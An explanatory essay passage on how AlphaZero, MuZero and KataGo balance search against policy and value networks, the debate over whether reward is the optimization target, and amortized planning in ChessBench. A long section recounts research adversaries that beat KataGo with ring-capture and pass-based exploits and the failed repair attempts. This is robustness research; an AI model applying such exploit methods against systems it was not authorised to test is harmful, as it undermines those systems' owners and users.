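An experiment by Hamrick and colleagues supports this idea. They replaced the search in trained MuZero programs with breadth-first search, which tries every move in turn, ignores the policy network and picks the move with the highest estimated value. Performance collapsed with any amount of this search. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, five simulations are enough to try each of the five possible actions once, and with that much search the programs played much worse than they did straight from the policy network.

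The collapse also happened when Hamrick and colleagues gave the search an exact simulator in place of MuZero's learned model, so the model's errors can't explain it. They suggest that the value network is least accurate for moves to which the policy network gives low probability, and breadth-first search tries those moves anyway. If so, the policy network also keeps the search among positions where the value estimates are fairly reliable.

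Lin et al. (2024), in *Limitations in Planning Ability in AlphaZero*, found a related weakness in 4-in-a-row, a game that researchers use to study human planning. AlphaZero learned to play whole games well but failed 93% of the puzzles they tested it on. Adding a value function based on human play to the policy and value outputs improved puzzle accuracy by 15%, but AlphaZero still failed most of the puzzles. The improvement came from changing the network outputs that the search uses. The results also show that winning games is weak evidence of accurate planning in any one position.

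Frankston and Howard tested how much playing strength is lost if the policy network alone chooses which lines of play to explore. In their search, each position uses one simulation and divides the rest among its moves in proportion to the policy network's prior, regardless of what the search finds. The search compares the moves only afterwards, as values pass back up the tree. They played 64 games of Othello against the ordinary search, with both programs using the same network. With 256 simulations each, the new search lost by an average of 4.0 discs. With 512 simulations against 256, it won by an average of 7.2 discs.

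So in this game, redirecting the search towards promising lines helped less than doubling the simulations would have. (The new search is also much faster because it can evaluate positions in large batches, and Frankston and Howard report that it trains equally good networks in about a third of the time.) Othello is a fairly simple game and 64 games is a small sample, so this may not hold for chess. But the result suggests that the search matters more for comparing outcomes than for choosing lines, which can mostly be left to the policy network.

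### Visit counts as a compromise

It is possible to be more precise about how the search balances its own estimates against the policy network's guess. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, showed that AlphaZero's visit counts approximate the solution to an optimization problem. The problem is to find the move probabilities y that maximize

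Σ y(a) × Q(a) − λ × KL(P, y)

The first part is the average estimated value of the moves, using the search's Q for each move a. The second is a penalty for departing from the prior P. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

KL(P, y) = Σ P(a) × log(P(a) / y(a))

This is zero when y equals the prior. It becomes infinite if y gives no probability to a move that the prior considers possible, so the solution never abandons a move completely. The weight of the penalty is

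λ = c × √N / (k + N)

Here N is the number of simulations so far, k is the number of legal moves, and c is the constant from the selection rule.

The connection comes from rewriting that rule. Let s be a move's share of the visits, counting one extra visit for every move to avoid dividing by zero, so that s = (1 + n) / (k + N). The score that the search uses to select moves then becomes

score = Q + λ × P / s

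If one move has a higher score than the others, the search visits it, its share rises and its exploration bonus falls. The search is therefore always pushing the scores towards each other. Frankston and Howard point out that the solution to the optimization problem is exactly the point where all the scores are equal. If u is this common score, each move's probability is

y(a) = λ × P(a) / (u − Q(a))

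with u set so that the probabilities add up to one.

The formula closely matches the search in the worked example from the first section, which has priors of 0.7 and 0.3. After ten simulations, both give A a 30% share and B 70%. After 800, the formula gives A 4.8% and the search gives it about 5%.

Grill and colleagues also tested the idea with a scaled-down MuZero. They used the exact solution instead of the visit counts to select moves in the tree, to play and to train the policy network. In Ms. Pacman, which has at most 18 actions, the modified program was much better than the original with 5 simulations per move, and the two were about equal from 24 simulations on. This would be expected if the visit counts get closer to the exact solution with more simulations. In some other Atari games, the modified program was still ahead at 50 simulations, perhaps because positions deep in the tree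 get few visits whatever the total.

This result complicates the picture of the search as an agent trying to win. The search approximately maximizes the estimated game result minus a penalty for disagreeing with the policy network. AlphaZero's designers didn't write this objective into the code. They chose the selection rule by hand, and Grill and colleagues later worked out what it approximates. Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, the Q values count as the objective, and the penalty is a side effect of how the search divides its time.

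### How fast the penalty fades

The weight of the penalty determines how strongly the prior constrains the search. The table gives this weight for a position with 30 legal moves, which is typical of chess. The third column is Frankston and Howard's simpler version, c / √N, which leaves out the extra visit for each move. The last column is Grill and colleagues' upper limit on the difference between a move's visit share and its exact probability, (k − 1) / (k + N).

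| Simulations | Weight λ | Weight without extra visits | Largest gap in a move's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.079c | 0.316c | 73 points |
| 100 | 0.077c | 0.100c | 22 points |
| 800 | 0.034c | 0.035c | 3.5 points |
| 10,000 | 0.010c | 0.010c | 0.3 points |

Grill and colleagues describe λ as decreasing with the number of simulations, but in their formula it rises until the number of simulations equals the number of legal moves, then falls. With 30 legal moves, it peaks at 0.091c. The rise comes from the extra visits, which make up most of the total when there are few simulations. The simpler version falls from the start, and the two nearly agree by 800 simulations.

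At ten simulations, neither version is very informative about a position with 30 moves. The search cannot have tried most of the moves, and the visit shares could differ from the exact solution by as much as 73 percentage points. In practice, the prior determines which few moves the search considers.

Suppose, for example, that the policy network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B a probability of 5%, and 28 other moves share the remaining 35%. All moves except B have a value of 0, and c is 1. According to the formula, the search gives B as much probability as A when B's value is about 1.42 × λ higher. At 800 simulations this lead is 0.048 on the scale from −1 to +1, or 2.4 percentage points of expected score. At 10,000 simulations it is 0.7 points. A larger c increases these figures in proportion.

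At 800 simulations, if the policy network gives one move a twelfth of the probability of another, the less likely move needs only a small advantage to catch up, provided the search has found that advantage.

This condition matters because the formula treats the Q values as given. In the first section's other example, where the better move, B, had a prior of 0.01, the formula for 800 simulations gives B 88% of the probability. The real search gave B only 27% of its visits because it tried B so late. Grill and colleagues' limit on the gap doesn't apply here, since it assumes that the exact solution stays fixed during the search, and the first visit to B changes that solution completely. The prior influences which moves the search discovers much more than it influences how the search ranks moves it has already examined.

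### The search's share of the choice

The search's influence on the choice of move depends on the number of simulations relative to the number of legal moves. In chess, MuZero's 800 simulations per turn are enough for the search's estimates to outweigh the prior unless the moves are close in value or the policy network gives the best one a very low probability. The policy network has considerably more influence in Go and Atari. A Go position can have about 360 legal moves, so 800 simulations average little more than two per legal move, and the limit on the gap rises to 31 points. In Atari, MuZero uses 50 simulations for up to 18 actions, and the limit is 25 points.

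AlphaZero's matches are at the other extreme. The search examines millions of positions per move, so the direct effect of the prior at the root almost disappears. The prior still has a strong effect deeper in the tree, because most positions in any search tree get only a few visits and the prior largely decides where those visits go. Each Q value at the root is an average over such positions, so the prior still affects it indirectly.

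More simulations give the search more influence over which action is chosen, but they do not always lead to better choices. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero performed as well as a search using the perfect rules of Go even at ten seconds a move, about a hundred times its thinking time in training. In Atari, its scores levelled off at around 100 simulations. Hamrick and colleagues gave MuZero up to 625 simulations on a range of tasks other than Go, and its median result was 4.7 percentage points lower than with the normal number. They suspect that small errors in the learned model accumulate over long sequences of actions. When they used an exact simulator instead, the median gain was only about 2 points.

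So in chess, with 800 simulations or more, it is fair to say that the search makes the choice whenever there is a clear difference between the moves it has examined. But the policy network largely determines which moves and replies the search examines, and the value network provides the standard for comparing them, except in lines that reach the end of the game.

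## The reward, the value network and what the system is trying to do

The search in AlphaZero and MuZero compares moves using numbers that come almost entirely from the networks, so what the system is trying to do depends on what those numbers measure. The scoring rule gives a finished game +1, 0 or −1, and the value network's estimates stand in for that score in unfinished positions. But those estimates might mostly track a proxy that usually goes along with winning, such as having more pieces than the opponent.

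In most positions, the scoring rule, the value network's estimate and the piece count agree. They can disagree when, for example, a player can give up the queen to force checkmate a few moves later. The scoring rule gives the final position +1, the piece count drops sharply after the sacrifice, and the value network's estimate could be close to either, depending on what it has learned.

The scoring rule and the value estimates are also in different places. AlphaZero's developers wrote the scoring rule into its search, while MuZero gets it only through the results of its training games. The value estimates, and any proxy behind them, are in the network's weights, where nobody can look them up directly.

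### How a proxy could survive training

Training pushes the value network towards the real results, but it pushes only weakly in rare positions. Suppose the value network does nothing but count pieces, and players who are a knight ahead win 70% of their games and lose the other 30%. The average result is 0.4, so 0.4 is the best estimate for a network that looks only at the pieces. Now suppose that players who are a knight ahead but have an exposed king win only 20% and lose 80%. Their average result is −0.6. The network still estimates 0.4, and this adds to its average squared error in those positions:

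(0.4 − (−0.6))² = 1

If one training position in 100 is of this kind, ignoring the king adds 0.01 to the average over all positions, and training will probably correct it. If only one in a million is, ignoring the king adds 0.000001, and the network may never learn the exception. So we should expect the value network to track winning closely in common positions and to rely more on proxies in rare ones.

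### The dispute over reward

*Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), by the AI safety researcher Alex Turner, set off a dispute about whether AlphaZero optimizes its reward. Turner was criticising the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim in *Superintelligence* that reinforcement learning typically creates a system that seeks to maximize a reward signal. Turner thinks this is a confusion, and that reward is a tool for controlling how strongly training changes the network.

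This is easiest to see in REINFORCE, one of the simplest reinforcement learning methods. The program plays a game, and training then changes the network's weights for each move a that the program played:

change in weights = learning rate × z × gradient of log p(a)

The gradient is the direction that makes the move more likely, and z is the game's result. The update makes every move the program played more likely after a win and less likely after a loss. The reward sets the size and sign of the change, but the trained network doesn't need to contain any estimate of the reward. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* makes the same point about PPO, a newer relative of REINFORCE, which multiplies the gradient by roughly how much better the result was than expected.

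Turner had made the argument earlier in *Reward is not the optimization target*, which defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without doing its task over doing the task without getting reward. If the task is to eat pizza, a reward optimizer would choose the reward over the pizza. A note added in 2023 limits the essay to methods like REINFORCE and PPO, which do not plan with a model of the environment.

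AlphaZero plans, and it trains its value network to predict the result instead of using the result as a multiplier. One commenter on Turner's 2024 post therefore accused him of ignoring AlphaZero as an inconvenient exception.

Turner replied that reward is not AlphaZero's target either. He argued that a system that searches with a value network trained on reward need not aim at reward. It might aim at something that correlated with reward during training, such as capturing pieces. He would agree that the system optimizes reward if most of the optimization came from searching over the reward itself, but he thinks most of it comes from the learned evaluation.

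The critic answered that tree search converges on the right answer. If the tree grows for long enough, every line in it ends in a finished game with its true result, and errors in the value network no longer affect the answer. On this view the network is only a cache, a store of earlier results that saves a program from working them out again, and adding a cache to a function doesn't change what it computes. The critic added that how the program was trained doesn't matter, because it would still be searching through a game with a hard-wired reward at the end.

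The two sides disagree less than it first seems. In chess and Go, the program computes the reward from the board using the rules, so no move gets the reward without winning the game, and Turner's pizza test has no equivalent. In a separate discussion of AlphaGo Zero, one participant argued that no amount of computing power would lead it to take over more computers to play better Go, because it searches only over Go moves. The two sides still disagree about whether the system pursues the true result or the value network's approximation of it.

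### Few lines reach the end of a game

The convergence argument is correct about a search without limits, but it is less clear how much it tells us about the searches that programs actually run. The Q value that the search computes for a move can be split into two parts:

Q = f × R + (1 − f) × V

Here f is the share of simulations through the move that reached a finished game, R is the average true result of those simulations, and V is the average of the value network's estimates in the rest. The critic claims that f approaches 1 as the search grows, while Turner in effect claims that f is close to 0 in practice.

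For most of a chess game, Turner is right about f. With 30 legal moves in each position, there are 810,000 lines of four moves, counting both sides, and about 24 million lines of five. AlphaZero searches nearly five million positions a minute, so in that time it could cover every line only about four moves deep. A game of 40 moves a side has 80 moves, and there would be around 10¹¹⁸ lines of that length. The real search follows some lines much deeper than four moves, but it selects those lines using the networks.

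A small f can still change the program's choice when there is a good alternative. Suppose a move loses by force, but the value network estimates 0.98 for every unfinished position after it (a 99% chance of winning if there are no draws). If 4% of the simulations reach the true result of −1, Q falls to about 0.90, and the program will eventually prefer another move with an estimate of 0.95. Correcting the estimate takes a much larger f, because Q doesn't drop to 0, the value of an even game, until about half of the simulations reach the end.

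Near the end of a game, most lines finish within the search, so AlphaZero evaluates them with the scoring rule instead of the value network. Neither side of the dispute is therefore right about AlphaZero in general.

MuZero is an easier case because its search never receives a true result, so f is always 0. With unlimited search it would converge on the best play in its learned model, and any errors in the model would remain. Since MuZero nevertheless matched AlphaZero, its target must be very close to winning in the positions it usually meets. That closeness must come from training having made the estimates accurate, since the convergence argument can't explain it.

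The comparison with a cache also has a weakness, because a working cache returns exactly what the program would have computed, while the value network only estimates it and is bound to make some errors.

### Winning and winning by more

The critic supported the convergence argument by noting that Go programs that use tree search have a reputation for giving up stones or territory when ahead, if this makes the win safer, and for taking big risks when behind. Go is a good game for this kind of test because a player can win by half a point or by a hundred, and AlphaZero's training rewards both equally.

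Suppose a program that is ahead can choose between two moves. Move A is certain to win by 1 point. Move B has a 90% chance of winning by 20 points and a 10% chance of losing by 5. The average margin is 1 point for A and 17.5 points for B, but AlphaZero's value network would output +1 for A and only +0.8 for B. A program would therefore play A if it maximizes its chance of winning and B if it maximizes its average margin.

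The preference for risk reverses when the program is behind. Suppose move C certainly loses by 1 point, while move D has a 10% chance of winning by 1 point and otherwise loses by 30. D has a much worse average margin (−26.9 points against −1), but only D can win.

If the programs do play like this, they aren't pursuing territory, which is the most obvious proxy for winning in Go. We can't tell from this evidence whether they pursue the scoring rule or the value network's estimates, since both ignore the margin. The evidence is also mostly impressions from watching games. A careful test would require collecting positions like these and counting the programs' choices.

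Developers can also train a program on the score. *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (Pasqualini, Amato and colleagues, 2022) treats the choice between score and win rate as a choice of reward for reinforcement learning. In the example above, a value network trained to predict the average margin would lead the same search to play B. Nothing in the search would prevent this, because the preference for safe wins comes from the results that the value network learned to predict.

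A network can also contain information about a proxy without the program pursuing it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, has a network that predicts which player will own each point on the board. This output speeds up learning but has no role in choosing moves, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022). Finding that a network represents territory or material therefore does not by itself show that either is part of the program's goal.

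### The attacks on KataGo

KataGo also provides the best test of whether search corrects the value network's errors. It has the same basic design as AlphaZero and learns by self-play. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary program to beat it.

The adversary started from random weights and played against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. Its search used KataGo's policy network to predict KataGo's replies. The early training games were against weak versions of KataGo without search, and the later ones were against the strongest version with up to 131,072 simulations per move. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

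The adversary is a bad Go player that loses to human amateurs. It wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounding the ring and capturing it. (In Go, a player captures a group by filling all the empty points next to it.) Human players can see the danger easily. These are its results against the strongest KataGo network of the time:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
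|---|---|---|
| None (policy network only) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 simulations KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million simulations take more than an hour per move, even on high-end consumer hardware.

These results give both sides of the dispute some support. The adversary wins less often when KataGo searches more, as the convergence argument predicts, and a commenter who defended search had predicted that programs without it would be even easier to exploit. But more search corrects the errors extremely slowly. The adversary's win rate fell by about 7.5 percentage points for each tenfold increase in simulations. If this continued, KataGo would need around ten billion simulations per move to win half its games, which would take over a month per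 move on the same hardware. The projection is crude, and the difference between 82% and 72% in the last two rows could easily be chance, since each row covers only 50 games.

The size of the game helps explain the slow decline. In a Go position with 200 legal moves, ten million simulations could cover every line only about three moves deep. Beyond that, the search relies on policy and value outputs from the same network that fails to detect the danger to the ring.

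Other Go programs share this weakness. Wang and colleagues report that a separate group attacked a private replica of AlphaZero and won 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when it used 800 simulations. Wang and colleagues' own adversary, trained only against KataGo, beat two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero in 6.1% of games and ELF OpenGo in 3.5%. One of the team, a strong Go player, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online without computer help.

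*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* describes the errors it found in AlphaZero's networks as "disguised by search". In Go, search hides such errors from ordinary opponents, but not from an opponent that deliberately looks for them.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

If the errors were few and scattered, training should remove them. From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. This worked against the original adversary, which won none of its 50 games against a May 2023 version of KataGo that used just 32 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 simulations.

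Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first was the developer's method, which by then had used over twice as much training on such positions. The second was nine rounds in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer.

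They chose the transformer because KataGo's developer had suggested that a convolutional network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule would fail for large groups. Their transformer program played at roughly the level of top humans with 32,768 simulations and won two of three games against professionals.

Newly trained adversaries beat all three. The table includes the 2023 result from Wang and colleagues for comparison.

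| Defended program | Attack | Defender's simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, trained in the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
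| After nine rounds | Ring, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The nine-round defence made the program harder to attack. The separately trained adversary won 81% of games at 512 simulations but almost none at 4,096. In each round, KataGo learned to win more than 95% of games against the adversary it had just trained against, but the next adversary usually found a new version of the same attack. These versions differed mainly in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it. Tseng and colleagues say that the differences are subtle to humans and do not make the attack much harder to defend against.

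They conclude that the weakness probably comes from self-play training or from deep learning more generally. A program that only plays against itself meets an opponent with the same blind spots, so neither side learns to exploit them. No later study appears to have reported a Go program that withstands newly trained attackers.

### A mistake about winning or a different goal

KataGo reliably plays moves that lose the ring and then the game. It may be mistaken about how to win, or it may not really be trying to win. A driver who follows an old map to a station that has moved still wants to get there. We can tell because the driver starts looking for the station after finding an empty lot.

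There is similar evidence for KataGo. Wang and colleagues tracked its estimate of its chance of winning during games against the adversary. The estimate usually stays above 99% for most of the game, then suddenly falls to near zero, often just one move before the adversary captures the ring. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, the estimate can remain high many moves after KataGo has irreversibly lost the group.

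KataGo's estimates fell suddenly when the ring was captured. If they had been high because the network gave no weight to losing the ring, they should have stayed high. The network therefore does evaluate the loss as very bad, and its earlier high estimates must have come from failing to predict the capture.

The effect of more search also suggests that the value network has made a wrong estimate rather than learned a wrong goal. If it had learned a goal by which these positions were good, KataGo would pursue that goal more effectively with a longer search, and should lose at least as often. Instead it loses less often, and Wang and colleagues found that it also judges the decisive positions more accurately. This test works less well when many lines of search reach the end of the game, because the scoring rule would then correct a wrong goal as well as a wrong estimate, but few lines do so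 in the middle of a Go game.

Wang and colleagues also compared the network's internal activity in two positions that differed by one stone, which determined whether the ring was complete. The activity was similar up to a late layer, where a few channels (groups of units that respond to the same pattern across the board) differed strongly. Training on ring positions changed the same channels. These results look more like a fault in how the network assesses one kind of group than a general difference in what it values, although the researchers present them as a starting point for further work.

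It is even harder to think of a different goal that would make KataGo's move in the gift attack a good one. KataGo gives away two stones as if it could take one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. The network has an input that marks moves forbidden by this rule, and Tseng and colleagues point out that the exchange would not help KataGo even without the rule.

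A third possibility is that the value network's estimates are accurate for the games it learned to predict, which were KataGo's games against itself. If both players overlook the danger to the ring, its owner might well go on to win, so an estimate of 99% could be accurate for self-play but badly wrong against the adversary. Researchers could test this by starting many self-play games from ring positions and comparing the results with the estimates. The developer's training from such positions changed how the network plays them, which suggests that the estimates were partly wrong even for self-play, but the training also changed the policy network, so this evidence is inconclusive.

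The best evidence for a different goal is an earlier attack by Wang and colleagues that beat KataGo's policy network in 99.9% of games. The adversary leaves a few stray stones in KataGo's territory, KataGo passes, the adversary passes too, and the game ends. KataGo loses because the game is scored under the computer rules it trained with, which give a player no points for an area that also contains the opponent's stones. Human players normally agree to remove such stones before counting, and by that method KataGo would probably have won.

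The policy network therefore plays as if it were trying to win under human scoring. We could call this a mistake about the score or a different idea of winning, and both descriptions predict the same pass. With search, they make different predictions, because a search that looks two moves ahead can reach the double pass, where the programmed rules return a loss. Wang and colleagues found that the attack still worked against eight simulations per move. The adversary won 88% of games when it simulated KataGo's whole search and 15% when it used a model of KataGo that needed less compute. They describe the attack as carrying over only to very low levels of search.

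Whether an error counts as a mistake may not matter much for predicting what KataGo will do. By Dennett's test, a system's goal is the one that best predicts its behaviour. An observer who assumes that KataGo is trying to win will expect it to save the ring, and will be wrong in almost every game against the adversary. Assuming that it picks moves its own network rates highly gives much better predictions in these positions. In ordinary games, the two assumptions lead to nearly the same predictions.

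Endgame tables would allow a more direct test for proxies in chess. A researcher could collect positions where the side with more material is only drawing or is losing, and compare the value network's estimates with the tables. Errors in both directions would suggest ordinary inaccuracy, but if the network consistently overrated the side with more material, then material would be influencing its estimates beyond its real connection with winning. The researcher could then give the program positions where it must choose between keeping a piece and making a winning sacrifice, and increase the number of simulations until the search reaches the checkmate. A program that still kept the piece would be pursuing material, while one that switched to the sacrifice would have been using material as a guide to winning.

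## Amortized planning in the policy network

AlphaZero's policy network trains on the search's visit counts, so it learns to approximate in one pass the move choices that hundreds of simulations would produce. This is called amortized planning. A simple argument that the network has no goal is that it only predicts what a planner would choose and does not plan itself.

### Direct and amortized optimization

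Amortizing a computation means spreading the work over many uses. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) applies the idea to solving many similar versions of the same problem. A network learns to predict the solutions, and can then produce each new one many orders of magnitude faster than solving the problem from scratch.

The researcher Beren Millidge contrasts this with direct optimization in his post *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*. A direct optimizer works out the best answer to a situation when the situation arises, as a tree search does when it builds a new tree for a single move. An amortized optimizer has already learned from many situations and good answers to them, and it generalizes from those. In symbols:

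direct: g(x) = argmin over y in A of J(x, y)

amortized: g(x) = f(x; φ*), where φ* = argmin over φ of the average of L(y, f(x; φ))

Here x is the situation, g(x) is the system's answer, and argmin means the choice that minimizes the quantity after it. In the first formula, A is the set of available answers and J is the objective, which is higher for worse answers. In the second, f is a network with weights φ, and the average is over a dataset that pairs each situation x with a good answer y. L measures how far the network's answer is from y.

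This follows a version that a reader proposed in reply to Millidge, whose own formulas were for the statistical problem of inferring unknown quantities from data. The reader objected that his direct formula adjusts the parameters of a probability distribution, which a tree search doesn't do. It also used the joint distribution of the unknowns and the data instead of the distribution of the unknowns given the data. This error is harmless because the data are fixed, so the two distributions differ only by a constant factor and the same answer minimizes both formulas. In the amortized formula, the left side was the answer, although the right side chooses network weights. Other readers noticed that an early version maximized a loss, which would select the worst network.

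The reader's version uses L for both J and L, which hides the most important difference here. J measures how good a move is, while L measures only how accurately the network copies its target. In AlphaZero's search, the estimated result of the game serves as J, apart from the penalty for departing from the prior. In the policy network's training, L compares the network's probabilities with the search's visit shares. The same L would work just as well if the visit shares came from a search for losing moves.

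Amortized training can also use the objective itself. *Meta Optimal Transport* (2022) describes objective-based learning, which needs no solved examples because it applies J to the network's own answers:

φ* = argmin over φ of the average of J(x, f(x; φ))

REINFORCE uses the result of the game in its weight updates. AlphaZero's policy network is instead trained to match the move probabilities produced by search, so it learns the objective indirectly.

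Millidge illustrates the distinction by imagining unlimited computing power. A direct optimizer would then find the best answer, while an amortized one would find the best guess that its dataset supports. One reader replied that this depends on how people use the computing power, because they could produce more data with it. AlphaZero does this, using most of its training computation to generate games.

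### Expert iteration

AlphaZero combines direct and amortized optimization in a loop. The search optimizes directly, using the network's amortized estimates, and its results become the training data for the next round of amortization. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) described this loop several months before the AlphaZero paper and called it expert iteration, with a tree search as the expert and a neural network as the apprentice.

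In each round, the apprentice plays against itself to generate positions. The expert searches each position, and a new apprentice learns to imitate the results. That apprentice then guides the next search, which makes the expert stronger. AlphaZero differs slightly because the search, rather than the network alone, plays the training games. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) treats both as forms of approximate policy iteration, an older method that alternates between improving a policy and learning the improved version. The improvement step in both looks several moves ahead instead of one.

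Anthony and colleagues tested the idea on Hex, a game in which players take turns placing stones and win by connecting their two sides of the board. They used an ordinary tree search with 10,000 simulations per move and no network. They trained one network to predict the search's chosen move and another to predict each move's share of visits, which is also AlphaZero's target. After 100,000 positions, the two networks mispredicted the search's move about equally often, 47.0% and 47.7% of the time, but the one trained on visit shares was about 50 Elo points stronger. Visit shares show when two moves are almost equally good, so training puts less weight on telling them apart and more on avoiding serious mistakes.

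They then trained this network on 300,000 more positions from its own play. It won 87 of 162 games against the search it had copied, so a single pass of the network was about as good as 10,000 simulations. That search was fairly weak, since it evaluated positions by playing random moves to the end of the game. When Anthony and colleagues used the network to guide the search, the combination ran half as fast but won 97% of games against the original search. Doubling the original search's simulations gave it a win rate of only 56%.

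The loop also lets planning accumulate. Suppose each search looks two moves ahead and the network learns the results perfectly. The next search then starts from evaluations that already account for two more moves. After ten rounds, the network's output would reflect consequences 20 moves away. Real networks learn these results imperfectly and pass some errors on to the next round, but the planning in a trained network can still go deeper than any of the searches that produced its data.

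### Whether predicting a planner is planning

One argument that the policy network has no goal is that it is trained to predict moves. A commenter on *Is AlphaGo actually a consequentialist utility maximizer* made this argument about AlphaGo, whose policy network learned to predict another player's moves rather than to maximize anything. AlphaZero's policy network learns to predict the program's own choices. *Dual policy as self-model for planning* (2023) calls this kind of network a self-model, because a planner needs some estimate of what it would do in later situations. Deep in AlphaZero's search tree, the policy network's probabilities serve as this estimate for both players.

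*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) used one network design for two purposes. One version learned from the moves of a strong search. The other, Maia-3, learned from human games on the website Lichess and predicts which move a person with a given rating will choose, with 57.1% accuracy. People who play badly are usually still trying to win, so a good predictor of their moves must also predict their mistakes. It would be strange to say that Maia-3, given a beginner's rating, is trying to win at a beginner's level. If Maia-3 is only a predictor, then AlphaZero's policy network may also be only a predictor, but of a much better player.

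This argument is correct about training but does not settle what happens inside the trained network. L requires the network to produce the search's answer but does not limit how it does so. Similarly, a network trained only to predict a calculator's output must be doing something equivalent to addition if it is right about large sums it has never seen. Predicting a planner might likewise require planning, as Hubinger and colleagues conjectured about chess.

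Millidge doubts that current networks can do much direct optimization in a single pass, because a pass has a fixed number of steps and lacks the loops and branching that tree search normally needs. Some readers thought he was too confident, since nobody knows what the simplest direct optimizer looks like and such networks can compute a very wide range of functions. Only evidence from inside the networks can resolve the disagreement.

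The other objection is that policy networks play well in positions they have never seen, which the tic-tac-toe table player could not do. Shah considers AlphaZero fairly goal-directed even without its search, and he says the same of OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which play the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II. In the same discussion, under *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, he gives the simpler example of a program that solves mazes by always keeping its right hand on the wall. He considers it somewhat goal-directed, although he finds it hard to see a model in it.

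The maze program shows why success in new situations is limited evidence. It escapes from any maze whose walls are all connected, including mazes it was never tested on, but it has no representation of the exit. If the target were in the middle of a maze, next to walls that aren't connected to the outer ones, the program could circle forever without reaching it. A policy network that plays well in new positions must have learned something general, but that could be a large collection of rules like the maze program's.

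### A network that imitates Stockfish

In AlphaZero, the search uses the network and the network is trained on the search's results, which makes it hard to tell how much of the search the network has absorbed. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang et al., 2024) introduced ChessBench, a dataset that allows a cleaner test because the planner, Stockfish 16, stays fixed while the networks learn to imitate it.

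Ruoss and colleagues took 10 million games from Lichess, which gave them about 530 million different positions. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on every legal move in each position, for a total of 15.3 billion evaluations. It scores positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, which they converted to a chance of winning:

win percentage = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × score))

An advantage of one pawn gives a win percentage of 59%, and an advantage of three pawns gives 75%. The range from 0 to 100% was divided into 128 equal intervals, and transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, were trained to predict the interval for a given position and move. To choose a move, the program runs the network on every legal move and plays the one with the highest predicted value.

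The labels took the equivalent of 8,864 days of computing. Stockfish needed about 1.5 seconds per position in this setting, and the largest network needed 57 milliseconds. The network would therefore have to choose about 520 million moves before the time saved repaid the labelling, which is roughly the number of positions that Stockfish labelled. (This leaves out the cost of training the network.)

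| Player | Tournament Elo | Lichess blitz rating against bots | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, 9 million parameters | 2025 | 2054 | 88.9% |
| Network, 136 million parameters | 2259 | 2156 | 94.5% |
| Network, 270 million parameters | 2299 | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move | 2711 | 2713 | 99.8% |

The largest network also played 174 games against people only and reached a grandmaster-level Lichess blitz rating of 2895, about 600 points higher than its rating against bots. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that ratings may be poorly matched between the two groups, that people resign lost positions while bots play on, and that bots punish tactical mistakes more severely. The comparison with Stockfish is more informative, because a gap of 412 Elo points means that the network would score only about 9% against the planner it learned to imitate.

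The program that uses these networks still searches one move deep, because it compares the predicted value of every legal move and plays the best. This makes it similar to the endgame table that stores results instead of moves. When Ruoss and colleagues instead trained a network on the same number of examples to name Stockfish's best move directly, it was about 250 Elo points weaker. They think this is probably because a single best move contains less information than a value, and that training on a full distribution over moves would close most of the gap. Anthony and colleagues' result with visit shares in Hex supports this view.

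The program also got some help from Stockfish during play. Stockfish reports a forced checkmate as a number of moves, but the dataset records every such position as a 100% chance of winning. The network therefore can't distinguish a mate in three from a mate in five, and it sometimes switched between winning plans until the game was drawn. To prevent this, Ruoss and colleagues had the program play Stockfish's choice among the network's top five moves whenever the network rated all five above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation confirmed this. Stockfish's help can't explain how the network reached winning positions, but the need for it shows that accurate estimates of the chance of winning were not always enough to finish a game.

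### Why memory is not the explanation

About 15% of the positions in ChessBench's ordinary test set also appear in the training data, mostly from openings. The puzzles are a better test because only 1.33% of their starting positions do. Suppose the largest network solved all 133 of these from memory. It solved about 9,540 of the 10,000 puzzles, so it would still have solved

(9,540 − 133) / (10,000 − 133) = 95.3%

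of the puzzles it had never seen. To solve a puzzle, the network must also find every move of the solution, not just the first.

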